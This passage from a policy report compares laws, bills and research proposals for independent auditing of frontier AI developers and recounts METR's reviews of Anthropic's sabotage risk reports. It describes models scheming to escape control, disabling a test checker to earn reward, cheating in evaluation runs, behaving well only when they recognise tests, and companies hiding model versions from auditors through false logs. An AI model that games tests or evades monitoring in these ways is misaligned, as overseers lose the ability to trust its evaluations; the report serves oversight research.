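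In June, OpenAI published a plan in which private assessors would do the evaluations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) responds that government evaluators would not depend on developers for their next contract. It adds that with only about five frontier developers, a government-run system could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. However, government evaluators would need far more staff than the US institute has.

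Anthropic has circulated a weaker bill. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The government would also have to persuade a court, The Next Web reported in October. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this could make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is today. Anthropic called its proposals "sensible policies" but has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

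None of these proposals is law, and any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January must be reintroduced. Meanwhile, the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

International declarations require less. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate", The Next Web reported, and set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

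### Reasons for leaving the judgement with developers

The shortage of qualified assessors is the reason against requiring outside assessment that recurs most clearly in the legislative record. It justifies delaying the requirement better than it justifies having none. Under California's abandoned 2030 date, prospective auditors would have known when to expect customers, as they now do under Illinois's 2028 date.

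New York's lawmakers also kept the rules consistent by copying California, so developers can prepare one set of documents for both states. Gallagher adds that, politically, getting any law passed meant building on the industry's existing frameworks.

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst whom Gallagher cites, argues that SB 53 is right to omit detailed requirements because the technology changes too fast for legislators to define the best standards. He may well be right about legislators, but someone also has to interpret the standards a company writes for itself. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it classified the model as High in cybersecurity. Critics said OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model pursuing its own goals. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for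 long periods. No outside body could settle the question before the release.

Industry groups worry about trade secrets. NetChoice, which represents technology companies, said the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier federal proposal could put such secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Illinois and the July version of FRONTIER address this concern by letting the authorities see more than the public does.

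Developers have the advantage of knowing their own models, but they work under pressure that an outsider with no stake in the release would not face. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

### The texts compared

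| Text | Duty | Assessor | Exceptions and limits | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Annual compliance audit | Third-party auditor | Largest models only | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Disclose how far outsiders took part | None required | Developer may use none | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as signed | Annual audit of safety protocols | Independent third party | Large developers only | Replaced before it took effect |
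| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Disclose how far outsiders took part | None required | Developer may use none | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual compliance audit | Independent third party | Revenue above $500 million | Takes effect in January 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Outside testing for systemic risks | Qualified independent evaluators | Similarly safe model, or no evaluator found | Voluntary; the AI Act behind it is enforceable |
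| EU AI Act, most listed high-risk uses | Conformity assessment | The provider | No notified body involved | Enacted, with duties phased in |
| EU AI Act, biometrics | Conformity assessment | Notified body | Internal control allowed if harmonised standards fully applied | Enacted, with duties phased in |
| FRONTIER Act | Audit and continuing assessment | Private verifiers, licensed by the Commerce Department | In the July text, continuing assessment for the very largest developers only | Revised bill, not law |
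| MONITOR Act | Evaluation and approval before release | Private verifiers; the government approves | Advanced models only | Bill, not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Tests before internal use and release | Government evaluators | Most duties start after 18 months | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic's bill | Periodic evaluation | Registered private evaluators | Government can block only for imminent, severe risks | Privately circulated draft |
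| Paris Call | Outside testing | Not fixed | Only "where appropriate" | Voluntary declaration |

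## 2025 to 2026: proposals for what an independent assessor of frontier AI would need

Laws and bills name an assessor and a duty but mostly leave open how the assessor would work. Researchers and evaluation groups have proposed answers since May 2025, and their proposals became much more demanding within sixteen months. The first describes an outsider who checks whether a company keeps its promises, while the latest describe someone who works in the company's offices and has the same access as a senior employee. The best evidence on who should choose and pay the assessor comes from an experiment with factories in India.

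### Checking a company against its own framework

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) explains how an outside reviewer could check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, without assessing the framework itself.

Because frameworks are often loosely worded, the reviewer may first translate them into controls, which are specific measures that a company either has in place or does not. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every model before release. One control could be that each model has a signed test report dated before its release, which the reviewer then asks to see.

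Homewood and colleagues outline three versions of the review. In the smallest, one of the Big Four accounting firms reads material such as organisation charts, and the company announces that a review took place but does not hold back any release until it has the result. In the fullest, the accountants work with experts in the relevant risks, interview staff, inspect code and return every 12 months. The company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. A company could truthfully call either version a third-party review.

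Research in other fields suggests that employees work more carefully when they expect an audit, and that they sometimes tell reviewers about lapses they have kept from senior managers. But outsiders also bring security risks. One study that Homewood and colleagues cite found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That is only about 12 a year in total, but a single theft of a frontier model's weights could do lasting damage.

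Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which does not assess the framework itself, from an "adequacy review", which assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are enough to control the risk.

### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a broader role for auditors. An auditor would verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against outside standards. The auditor would consider the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can mislead. For example, an audit may establish that a chatbot has good safeguards while the company's staff use a more capable version with fewer restrictions. Or the company may relax a filter the week after the audit, so that customers no longer use the system that was audited. Conclusions should therefore state their conditions and lapse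 when those conditions no longer hold.

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which express how much confidence an audit justifies. Each level gives auditors all the access of the previous level, plus more.

| Level | Access | Duration | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | A few weeks to a few months | The auditor's own tests and interviews with key staff, but heavy reliance on the company's statements | No glaring problem in the one system examined |
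| AAL-2, moderate | Some access to the inside of several systems; samples of training logs; safety cases; decision records; staff from several departments | Months | The auditor reruns some of the company's tests, removes safeguards and checks that customers use the audited model | Would catch carelessness and cherry-picked results in the areas sampled, but not determined concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models, training data and relevant internal messages; authority to examine anything | Several years | Continuous monitoring, an account of all major uses of computing power, and review of big decisions as they happen | Would catch most concealment |
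| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware and physical sites | Continuous | Several separate audit teams, checks built into the chips, unannounced inspections and rewards for whistleblowers | Would catch deliberate deception, even by a company with large resources |

Higher levels also require the auditor to be more independent. AAL-1 requires little more than disclosure of conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, the auditor must also have several sources of income, and people who move between developers and auditors must observe a waiting period. At AAL-3, someone other than the developer must pay for the audit, and an oversight body can inspect it. AAL-4 would probably need a government's involvement.

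Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and, soon, AAL-2 for the most advanced developers. Unlike IEC 61508, which ties the assessor's independence to the possible harm, they do not set a level for each degree of danger. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 the best of current practice and thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026. They guessed that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

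They loosely estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. If five developers each had one $2 million AAL-2 audit a year, the annual total would be $10 million, a small sum for this industry.

The levels measure confidence in the auditor's conclusion, which can be that the safeguards are bad. An AAL-4 audit could establish almost beyond doubt that a developer had described a dangerous model accurately.

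### The same model at the second and fourth levels

Suppose a developer's framework treats a model as dangerous if it solves 30% of 200 hacking tasks. Staff report that a new model solved 24 of them, or 12%, and the developer prepares to release it.

At AAL-2, the auditors start four months before the planned release. They pick 50 of the tasks at random and rerun them exactly as the staff did. The model solves six of them, which is again 12%, so the company reported its test accurately. Then the auditors remove the safeguards and give the model better tools and more attempts, and it solves 13, or 26%. With 50 tasks, the standard error is about six percentage points, so the rate for the full set could easily exceed 30%. The auditors ask for a rerun of all 200 tasks.

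The auditors also read the records of the release decision and interview the people involved. They learn that an engineer had proposed the better tools and a manager had refused for lack of time. After the release, the auditors compare statistical patterns in the answers customers receive with those in the tested model's answers, and the patterns match.

But a few of the company's staff also use a special version that the company trained on hacking tasks and left off the list of systems it gave the auditors. In an AAL-2 audit, the auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, so they would probably miss this version.

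At AAL-4, the auditors start with the hardware. The company's 100,000 AI chips provide 9 million chip-days over 90 days. Its declared training and use account for 8.6 million, and its logs record the chips as idle for the other 400,000. Checks built into the chips show that they were busy during that time. An unannounced visit and interviews lead the auditors to the special version, which solves 90 of the 200 tasks (45%). A second team confirms the chip-day count with its own tools.

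AAL-3 auditors would also have accounted for the computing power, but they assume that the monitoring works. False logs could have deceived them.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own criteria, so the auditors could criticise the 30% limit at either level, but they could not stop the release. The proposal relies mainly on others, such as customers, insurers, and governments that buy AI systems, to act on the report. Brundage and colleagues also advise auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

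### A senior employee's access

In September 2026, after the heads of several frontier developers had called for embedded evaluators, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed an open letter on the terms. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers. The letter, published on 18 September, sets five minimum conditions:

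1. Evaluators keep editorial control. Developers do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and do not make payment depend on the findings.
2. Each developer admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them publish their disagreements with each other and with its staff.
3. Evaluators can disclose their methods, findings, access and contract terms, and can speak directly to the board. Developers have a limited time to make redactions, and only to protect specific interests such as security, privacy and trade secrets.
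4. Evaluators have protection against retaliatory lawsuits and can count on funding even after an unflattering report.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who assess similar risks, including private conversations with staff.

Many signatories lead evaluation organisations that stand to gain from such arrangements. The conditions are still moderate, because they let a developer choose and pay its evaluators and give no one the power to delay a model.

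In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose that embedded evaluators examine at least how a developer monitors its own AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models pursue the intended goals. A developer that refuses a request for information would have to give a reason. The evaluators would work continuously, publish a detailed report at least every quarter, and say whether any redaction affects the conclusions.

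Under the proposed procedure for bad findings, a named senior employee answers for the company's response, and serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body. The company then publishes which recommendations it will adopt and reports on its progress. As the practice matures, unresolved concerns should go to a government body. The procedure makes it harder for a company to ignore a finding quietly, but the company could still reject a recommendation, publish its reasons and carry on.

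### Claims that an evaluator can refute

Employee-like access gives an evaluator so much material that someone has to decide what to look for. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (30 September 2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. The paper covers the risk that models scheme against their developers and escape human control. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

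A day later, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) listed four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developer uses to align and control it or its successors. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests found no tendency towards it, that the model never attempted it while the company's staff were using it, and that someone would notice if the model reasoned about it.

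To check the first claim, an evaluator would have to examine how the company trained the model. Apollo Research calls this a training-run assessment and says it could cover, among other things, intermediate versions of the model, the training tasks, the reward signals, and the developer's response to warning signs. Suppose a model earned full marks on a programming task by switching off the program that checked its work. An evaluator with access to the task's records might find that training had rewarded the model for disabling a control.

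An outsider who tests only the finished model would see none of this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that severe harm could occur inside the company before release, and that much of the risk depends on the company's procedures and controls. Models also increasingly recognise tests. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that a deceptive model with this ability could behave well in tests and differently in real use.

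A single log entry recording an attempt at subversion would refute the third claim, whereas confirming it would require complete logs and a reliable way to search them. This design therefore lets evaluators with little time do useful work by looking for counterexamples. But failing to find one in a brief search would only weakly support the claim.

### Why access is not evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses how to make evaluation results useful now that major developers have promised access. Access differs from evidence because an evaluator can see everything and still have no sound way to judge it.

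Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, supports roles for outside evaluators but worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because developers do not usually make structured, standard safety claims that someone could cleanly confirm or refute. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Developers report good scores on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests.

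*AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) argues that test developers work in the same industry as model developers and face the same commercial pressures. It adds that models and companies learn what evaluators look for, so scores improve without the models necessarily becoming safer. An embedded evaluator who relied on the developer's own tests would have the same problem.

Apollo's four claims partly answer Cotra's first objection by giving developers something definite to assert, but they do not answer the second, because there is no agreement on what counts as a "strong" test for subversion. Better access would help with the worry about training to the test, because an evaluator who can read the training data can look for material that resembles the test, which nobody can do by questioning the finished model. Until there are agreed methods, evaluators can publish the evidence behind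 a verdict so that others can check it.

### The Gujarat experiment

None of these proposals has direct evidence about how the way an AI auditor is chosen and paid affects its findings. The best evidence from other fields is a randomised trial by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many factories already had to submit a yearly report by an outside environmental auditor that each factory chose and paid.

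The trial covered 473 factories and lasted two years. The researchers randomly placed 233 factories under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- Auditors were assigned to factories at random.
- A central pool paid them a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of their measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

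Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Factories under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the reductions came mostly from the worst polluters.

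The trial is strong evidence that a formally separate auditor may report what the client wants if the client controls the next contract. It is weaker evidence for any single remedy, because it introduced the main changes together. For example, random assignment might have achieved little without the repeat measurements.

Frontier AI differs from the Gujarat factories in three ways. A second engineer can remeasure a chimney's particle emissions and compare them with the legal limit, but no instrument can settle the matter when two competent evaluators disagree about whether a model schemes, as they may. Gujarat's regulator could also punish a factory, which gave truthful reports practical consequences. Gujarat's auditors did broadly interchangeable work, while frontier AI has only a few specialised evaluators.

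The finding about incentives should apply to AI better than the exact remedy does, since AI evaluators also depend on developers for future contracts and access. Vague standards may make the problem worse, because an evaluator can soften a judgement without reporting a false number. Repeat checks and paying for accuracy would work for the parts of an assessment that produce numbers, such as success rates on hacking tasks. But when a judgement is disputed, paying for accuracy could reward evaluators for agreeing with whoever checks them.

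### Requirements under the five questions

The proposals and the Gujarat trial together suggest these requirements:

| Question | Requirement | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor? | Someone other than the developer assigns qualified assessors and checks a sample of their work | Gujarat trial |
| | The developer does not own or govern the assessor or have other significant business with it | AI Evaluator Forum |
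| | Several assessors cover different risks | AI Evaluator Forum |
| Who pays? | The money comes from a pool or another source the developer does not control | Gujarat trial; Brundage and colleagues at AAL-3 |
| | Funding does not depend on a favourable finding and continues after a bad one | AI Evaluator Forum |
| What may the assessor see? | Whatever a senior employee assessing the same risk may see, with reasons for any refusal | Charnock and colleagues |
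| | The assessor can rerun the developer's tests and add new ones | Brundage and colleagues |
| Who controls publication? | The assessor does, and the developer may redact only for narrow, agreed reasons | AI Evaluator Forum |
| | The report describes the limits on access and whether redactions affect the conclusions | Charnock and colleagues |
| What follows from a bad finding? | It goes directly to the board and, if unresolved, to a public body | Charnock and colleagues |
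| | Someone outside the developer can delay the model | Aviation certification |

The last requirement comes from aviation because none of the proposals for AI assessors firmly includes it. In the fullest compliance review, the developer delays certain actions, but under its own rules.

### Where the requirements conflict

Deep access to a developer tends to make evaluators less independent of it. An evaluator who spends two years in a developer's office learns where the important records are and whom to ask, but she also makes friends there, hears daily why the deadline matters, and may hope for a job. Replacing evaluators every few months would protect their judgement but waste much of what they had learned. One compromise is to have embedded staff collect the evidence and colleagues who have never worked inside the company judge it, though each assessment would then need more specialists.

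A funding pool can assign auditors at random only if several are qualified, and skilled auditors are scarce. If one organisation is much better than the others at detecting scheming, a random draw would often choose a worse assessor, and restricting the draw to the best would leave one candidate. Waiting periods and bans on shareholdings further reduce the number of eligible auditors. The pool's managers could instead choose by expertise and have a second organisation recheck part of the work. This loses the protection of a random draw, but the developer still doesn't choose its own assessor.

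Independent funding also does not guarantee an independent assessment. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, an online post, recommends that auditors be non-profits with several funders and not depend on any one of them. But under its plan, the developer would tell the auditor which tests it wanted at least a week before release, and could leave out any test it expected to fail.

Security measures that protect a developer's trade secrets can expose an evaluator's tests. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers supervise evaluators and limit what they take away, but a developer that watches an evaluator's screen also sees the test questions, which evaluators need to keep secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that results are hard to trust unless evaluators have privacy too. Brundage and colleagues describe software that can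 hide the model from the evaluator and the tests from the developer. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried it, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Until it works for frontier models, a developer could have a separate security team supervise evaluators and forbid that team from sharing what it sees with the people who train models. Companies use similar teams during mergers to keep sensitive information from staff who could exploit it.

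Homewood and colleagues list self-censorship among the risks of outside review, and employees may say less if they expect their words to appear in a quarterly report. Private conversations and anonymous quotation would help, but in a small team colleagues may still guess who spoke. An evaluator can sometimes use what an employee says as a lead, find the same fact in the logs, and publish only the logs.

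## October 2025 to June 2026: outside reviewers read the developers' risk reports

METR was doing some of this work before most of the proposals appeared. It has tested models since March 2023, usually in partnership with their developers. Such tests show what a finished model can do, but not how the developer trained it or uses it internally. In January 2025, METR argued in one of its *Updates* that testing before release was not an adequate way to manage risk.

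In August 2025, METR began reviewing a developer's whole argument. The developer writes a risk report with its evidence and reasoning, and the reviewer looks for gaps and overconfident claims. This goes further than a compliance review because METR judged whether the evidence supported the conclusion. But Anthropic still framed the question and assembled most of the evidence.

### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

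Anthropic's pilot report assessed the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that help cause a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe the report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for a case that the company's policy would require for more capable models. They judged the risk from Claude Opus 4 very low but not completely negligible, arguing that the model was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. They also examined nine routes to catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of later models.

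METR received a draft on 20 August and reviewed it until late October. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what Anthropic supplied: full and redacted versions of the report, a draft review by an internal team, sample data from its tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for instance that no training had quietly reduced a dangerous ability. To check the answers, it asked to interview employees who had not seen them. It had completed only one interview by publication, and that employee's account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's.

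In one of its written answers, Anthropic said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Such pressure makes the written reasoning a less reliable guide to why the model acts as it does. When METR asked for details, Anthropic rechecked, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

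METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1, was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might act on bad goals without writing about them and might recognise some tests as tests, so good behaviour in those tests was weaker evidence than Anthropic believed. METR also found that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some routes, including poisoning training data.

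METR graded its objections as minor, significant or critical. A "significant" issue creates real doubt about a claim but leaves the main conclusion standing, while a "critical" issue would probably change that conclusion. METR found no critical issues. An earlier draft of the review had 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published one had 3 and 9, mostly because Anthropic had dealt with the others.

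Bowman and colleagues say the exercise, which included the internal team's review, led them to substantially revise their account of the threats. It also supported changes to how Anthropic trains its models that were meant to make the models' reasoning easier to monitor. They did not accept every criticism, and they published without waiting to resolve the remaining disagreements.

METR also judged the redactions, which concerned training methods, differences between models and internal research. It found them small, clearly marked and justified, so readers did not have to rely only on Anthropic's judgment. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added some information about one redacted passage, which concerned estimates of how much more computing power went into Opus 4 than into earlier models. METR could not directly verify those estimates.

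### The report on Claude Opus 4.6

On 11 February 2026, Anthropic sent METR a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR received the five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public, another draft review by the internal team, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again accepts that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it raises two major objections.

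One objection was that many of Anthropic's tests for hidden bad goals used artificial scenarios, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how often the model recognised these as tests or how that changed its behaviour. METR had also seen misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment missed. While measuring the two models' abilities, METR found that Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in 5, although it had not used identical software or checks for both. Cheating on a programming task is far less serious than sabotage, but an assessment that misses mild misbehaviour may also miss more serious misbehaviour. METR said it was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding bad goals from such an assessment.

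METR also objected that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees.

In private correspondence, Anthropic told METR that one experiment in the report had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors elsewhere.

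Anthropic revised the report and sent it back on 3 March, and METR then dropped two significant and six minor issues. One of these concerned Anthropic's original argument that dangerous goals would arise mainly from reinforcement learning. METR had objected that other stages of training could produce them too. METR published its reviews of both versions. METR (2026) recommends the review of the February version, which shows what Anthropic's own checks had missed. Someone who read only the later review would overestimate the quality of Anthropic's unaided work.

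### The section on automated research

Anthropic had also relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees when it decided in February that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. METR examined the survey more closely when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. This time, Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, summaries of its follow-up conversations with participants, an internal review, and some results from its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research.

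Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The result would have looked the same whether all 16 put the chance at 45% or at zero. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) also criticises the wording of one heading, which referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".

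Five employees at first gave more worrying answers. Three thought such a replacement likely and two thought it already possible. Anthropic asked these five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) points out that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR had made the same mistake in March, when it wrote that all five had changed their answers. It found the error only when Anthropic gave it more information about the follow-up, so it reached a more accurate result with the same expertise but better access.

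METR objected more broadly that Anthropic had ruled out only full automation. AI that ran all the experiments while people chose the direction of research could still speed up progress enough to be dangerous.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show this. On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It agreed because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of science.

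A reviewer who had to judge before release would have needed more evidence from Anthropic, because there would have been no months of public use to draw on. An assessor under IEC 61508 could have given a qualified acceptance and agreed a date for the missing evidence. METR could only recommend improvements, such as a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1%. It expected Anthropic to correct the count and to state that the survey had assumed only "modest" improvements, but neither correction would strengthen the evidence.

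### Four companies on the same terms

Each of these reviews started from a document that Anthropic had written. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR instead made its own assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Its access included the unedited reasoning of the companies' internal models. METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose in the public report that followed. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations, but not ones that would have been hard to stop.

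The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, as notice, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and gives several reasons.

Any company could leave without explanation until it had approved the release of its information, and METR would not have announced the departure. There is no sign that a fifth company joined, read a worrying private report and left, but if one had, the public report would still have covered four companies and readers would not have known that the fifth had taken part.

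Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting one. As a result, it did not mention the removal of a number of details that supported its main points.

METR also left out some unflattering claims that it says were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. A careful author might drop such claims about anyone. However, METR says that its need for strong working relationships with the companies influenced its judgement calls, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between them. A customer or legislator who wanted to know which company was the most careful therefore could not easily tell from the report.

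### METR's money and its ties to developers

The companies chose to take part, and Anthropic chose METR to review its reports. No outside body assigned METR or had the power to replace it. METR's expertise also limited its review of automated research, so it did not investigate whether AI research gives early warning of automation in fields such as biology or cybersecurity.

METR is in a much better financial position than an auditor paid by its client. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. METR says its supporters include charitable foundations, individual donors and UK AISI, and that a small part of its income comes from a contract with the EU's AI Office. In August 2026, it announced about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. That is nearly five times what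 it had estimated its three main programmes could use in 2026, so it could afford to lose any one client.

METR does accept free use of the companies' models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. In the IEEE's terms, developers do not control METR's budget, but they supply something it would otherwise have to buy. The companies' internal models are not for sale. A developer could therefore still put pressure on METR by withdrawing access.

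METR's conflict-of-interest policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes one such disclosure, in which METR says that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

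Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, is concerned instead that many evaluation groups share board members, former employers and funders connected with effective altruism, a charitable movement with many donors who worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Friendships with developers might make an evaluator too lenient, while funders who fear disaster might reward alarming findings. In these three reviews, METR accepted all of Anthropic's main conclusions but criticised the evidence for them, a pattern that does not clearly fit either bias. METR's own account of the Frontier Risk Report is better evidence of dependence than its staff's friendships, because it identifies specific choices that its relationship with developers affected.

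### Access, publication and bad findings

METR saw far more than a customer could, but it still had to trust Anthropic on important points. It held one staff interview for the pilot, could not verify the estimates of computing power, and read only summaries of the conversations about the survey. The review was close to the lowest assurance level that Brundage and colleagues propose, and it would not have caught a developer that set out to deceive METR.

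The developers had different powers over each publication:

| METR's report | Published | The developer's powers | Effect on METR's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report on Opus 4 | October 2025 | Review under a confidentiality agreement | None |
| Opus 4.6 report | March 2026 | Review, redaction and veto | One minor point reworded |
| Section on automated research | May 2026 | Review, redaction and veto | None |
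| Frontier Risk Report | May 2026 | Redaction and silent exit, but no approval of the report | Some supporting details removed |

Anthropic let METR say publicly that it was reviewing the two 2026 reports, so outsiders would probably have noticed a veto. That gave Anthropic a reason not to use one, though an evaluator that knows about a veto may still soften a draft to avoid it. METR wanted future agreements to allow only redaction. However, the veto still applied in October 2026 to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which Anthropic had commissioned before it gave METR staff access close to an employee's.

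None of the agreements specified what a developer had to do after a bad finding. Anthropic voluntarily rewrote passages, corrected errors and changed some of its training after reviewers had accepted its main conclusion. METR raised no critical issue in the three reviews, so those reviews provide no evidence of how Anthropic would respond if an outside reviewer concluded that a model already in use was too dangerous.

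## August to December 2026: evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In its earlier reviews, METR read Anthropic's reports and sent back questions. On 12 August 2026, a small METR team began work inside the company, using internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. By mid-November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both announced that outside evaluators would work with their staff and systems.

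### The September pledges

The announcements followed a run of incidents. After the July breach of Hugging Face, AI agents kept acting outside their instructions, about once every one to two weeks from late August, according to *Anthropic laisse des chercheurs regarder dans les coulisses de ses IA* (2026), an article on the French technology site Begeek. On 15 September, a US House of Representatives committee held a briefing on such incidents with Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face.

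By then, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and he called on the industry to slow down, as Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) recounts. In a passage that Gyges quotes, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess finished models and their training. Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for its competitors.

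Amodei wanted evaluators mainly so that companies could verify each other's promises to slow down. Safety engineers usually want an independent assessor for a different reason, which is that designers tend to overlook their own mistakes. The same people could do both jobs, but checking a designer's work requires judging whether a system is safe enough, while verifying a slowdown mostly requires accurate facts about what a company is training.

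OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on 12 September by promising evaluators the same level of access, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Both companies also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could meet that pledge, as described, by hiring an outsider for a narrow task, whereas the two chief executives had promised access like an employee's.

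### Anthropic's terms for METR and for others

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Six METR employees received company equipment, desks, internal tools and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto publication. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in predefined categories of sensitive material, but Anthropic also decides whether a passage belongs in one of those categories.

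METR may say publicly when Anthropic has used this right and whether a finding depends heavily on the missing material. This clearly improves on the earlier agreements. Jurkovic and colleagues called their October review, which still fell under the old terms, "relatively lightweight" because they had seen only Anthropic's internal Risk Report.

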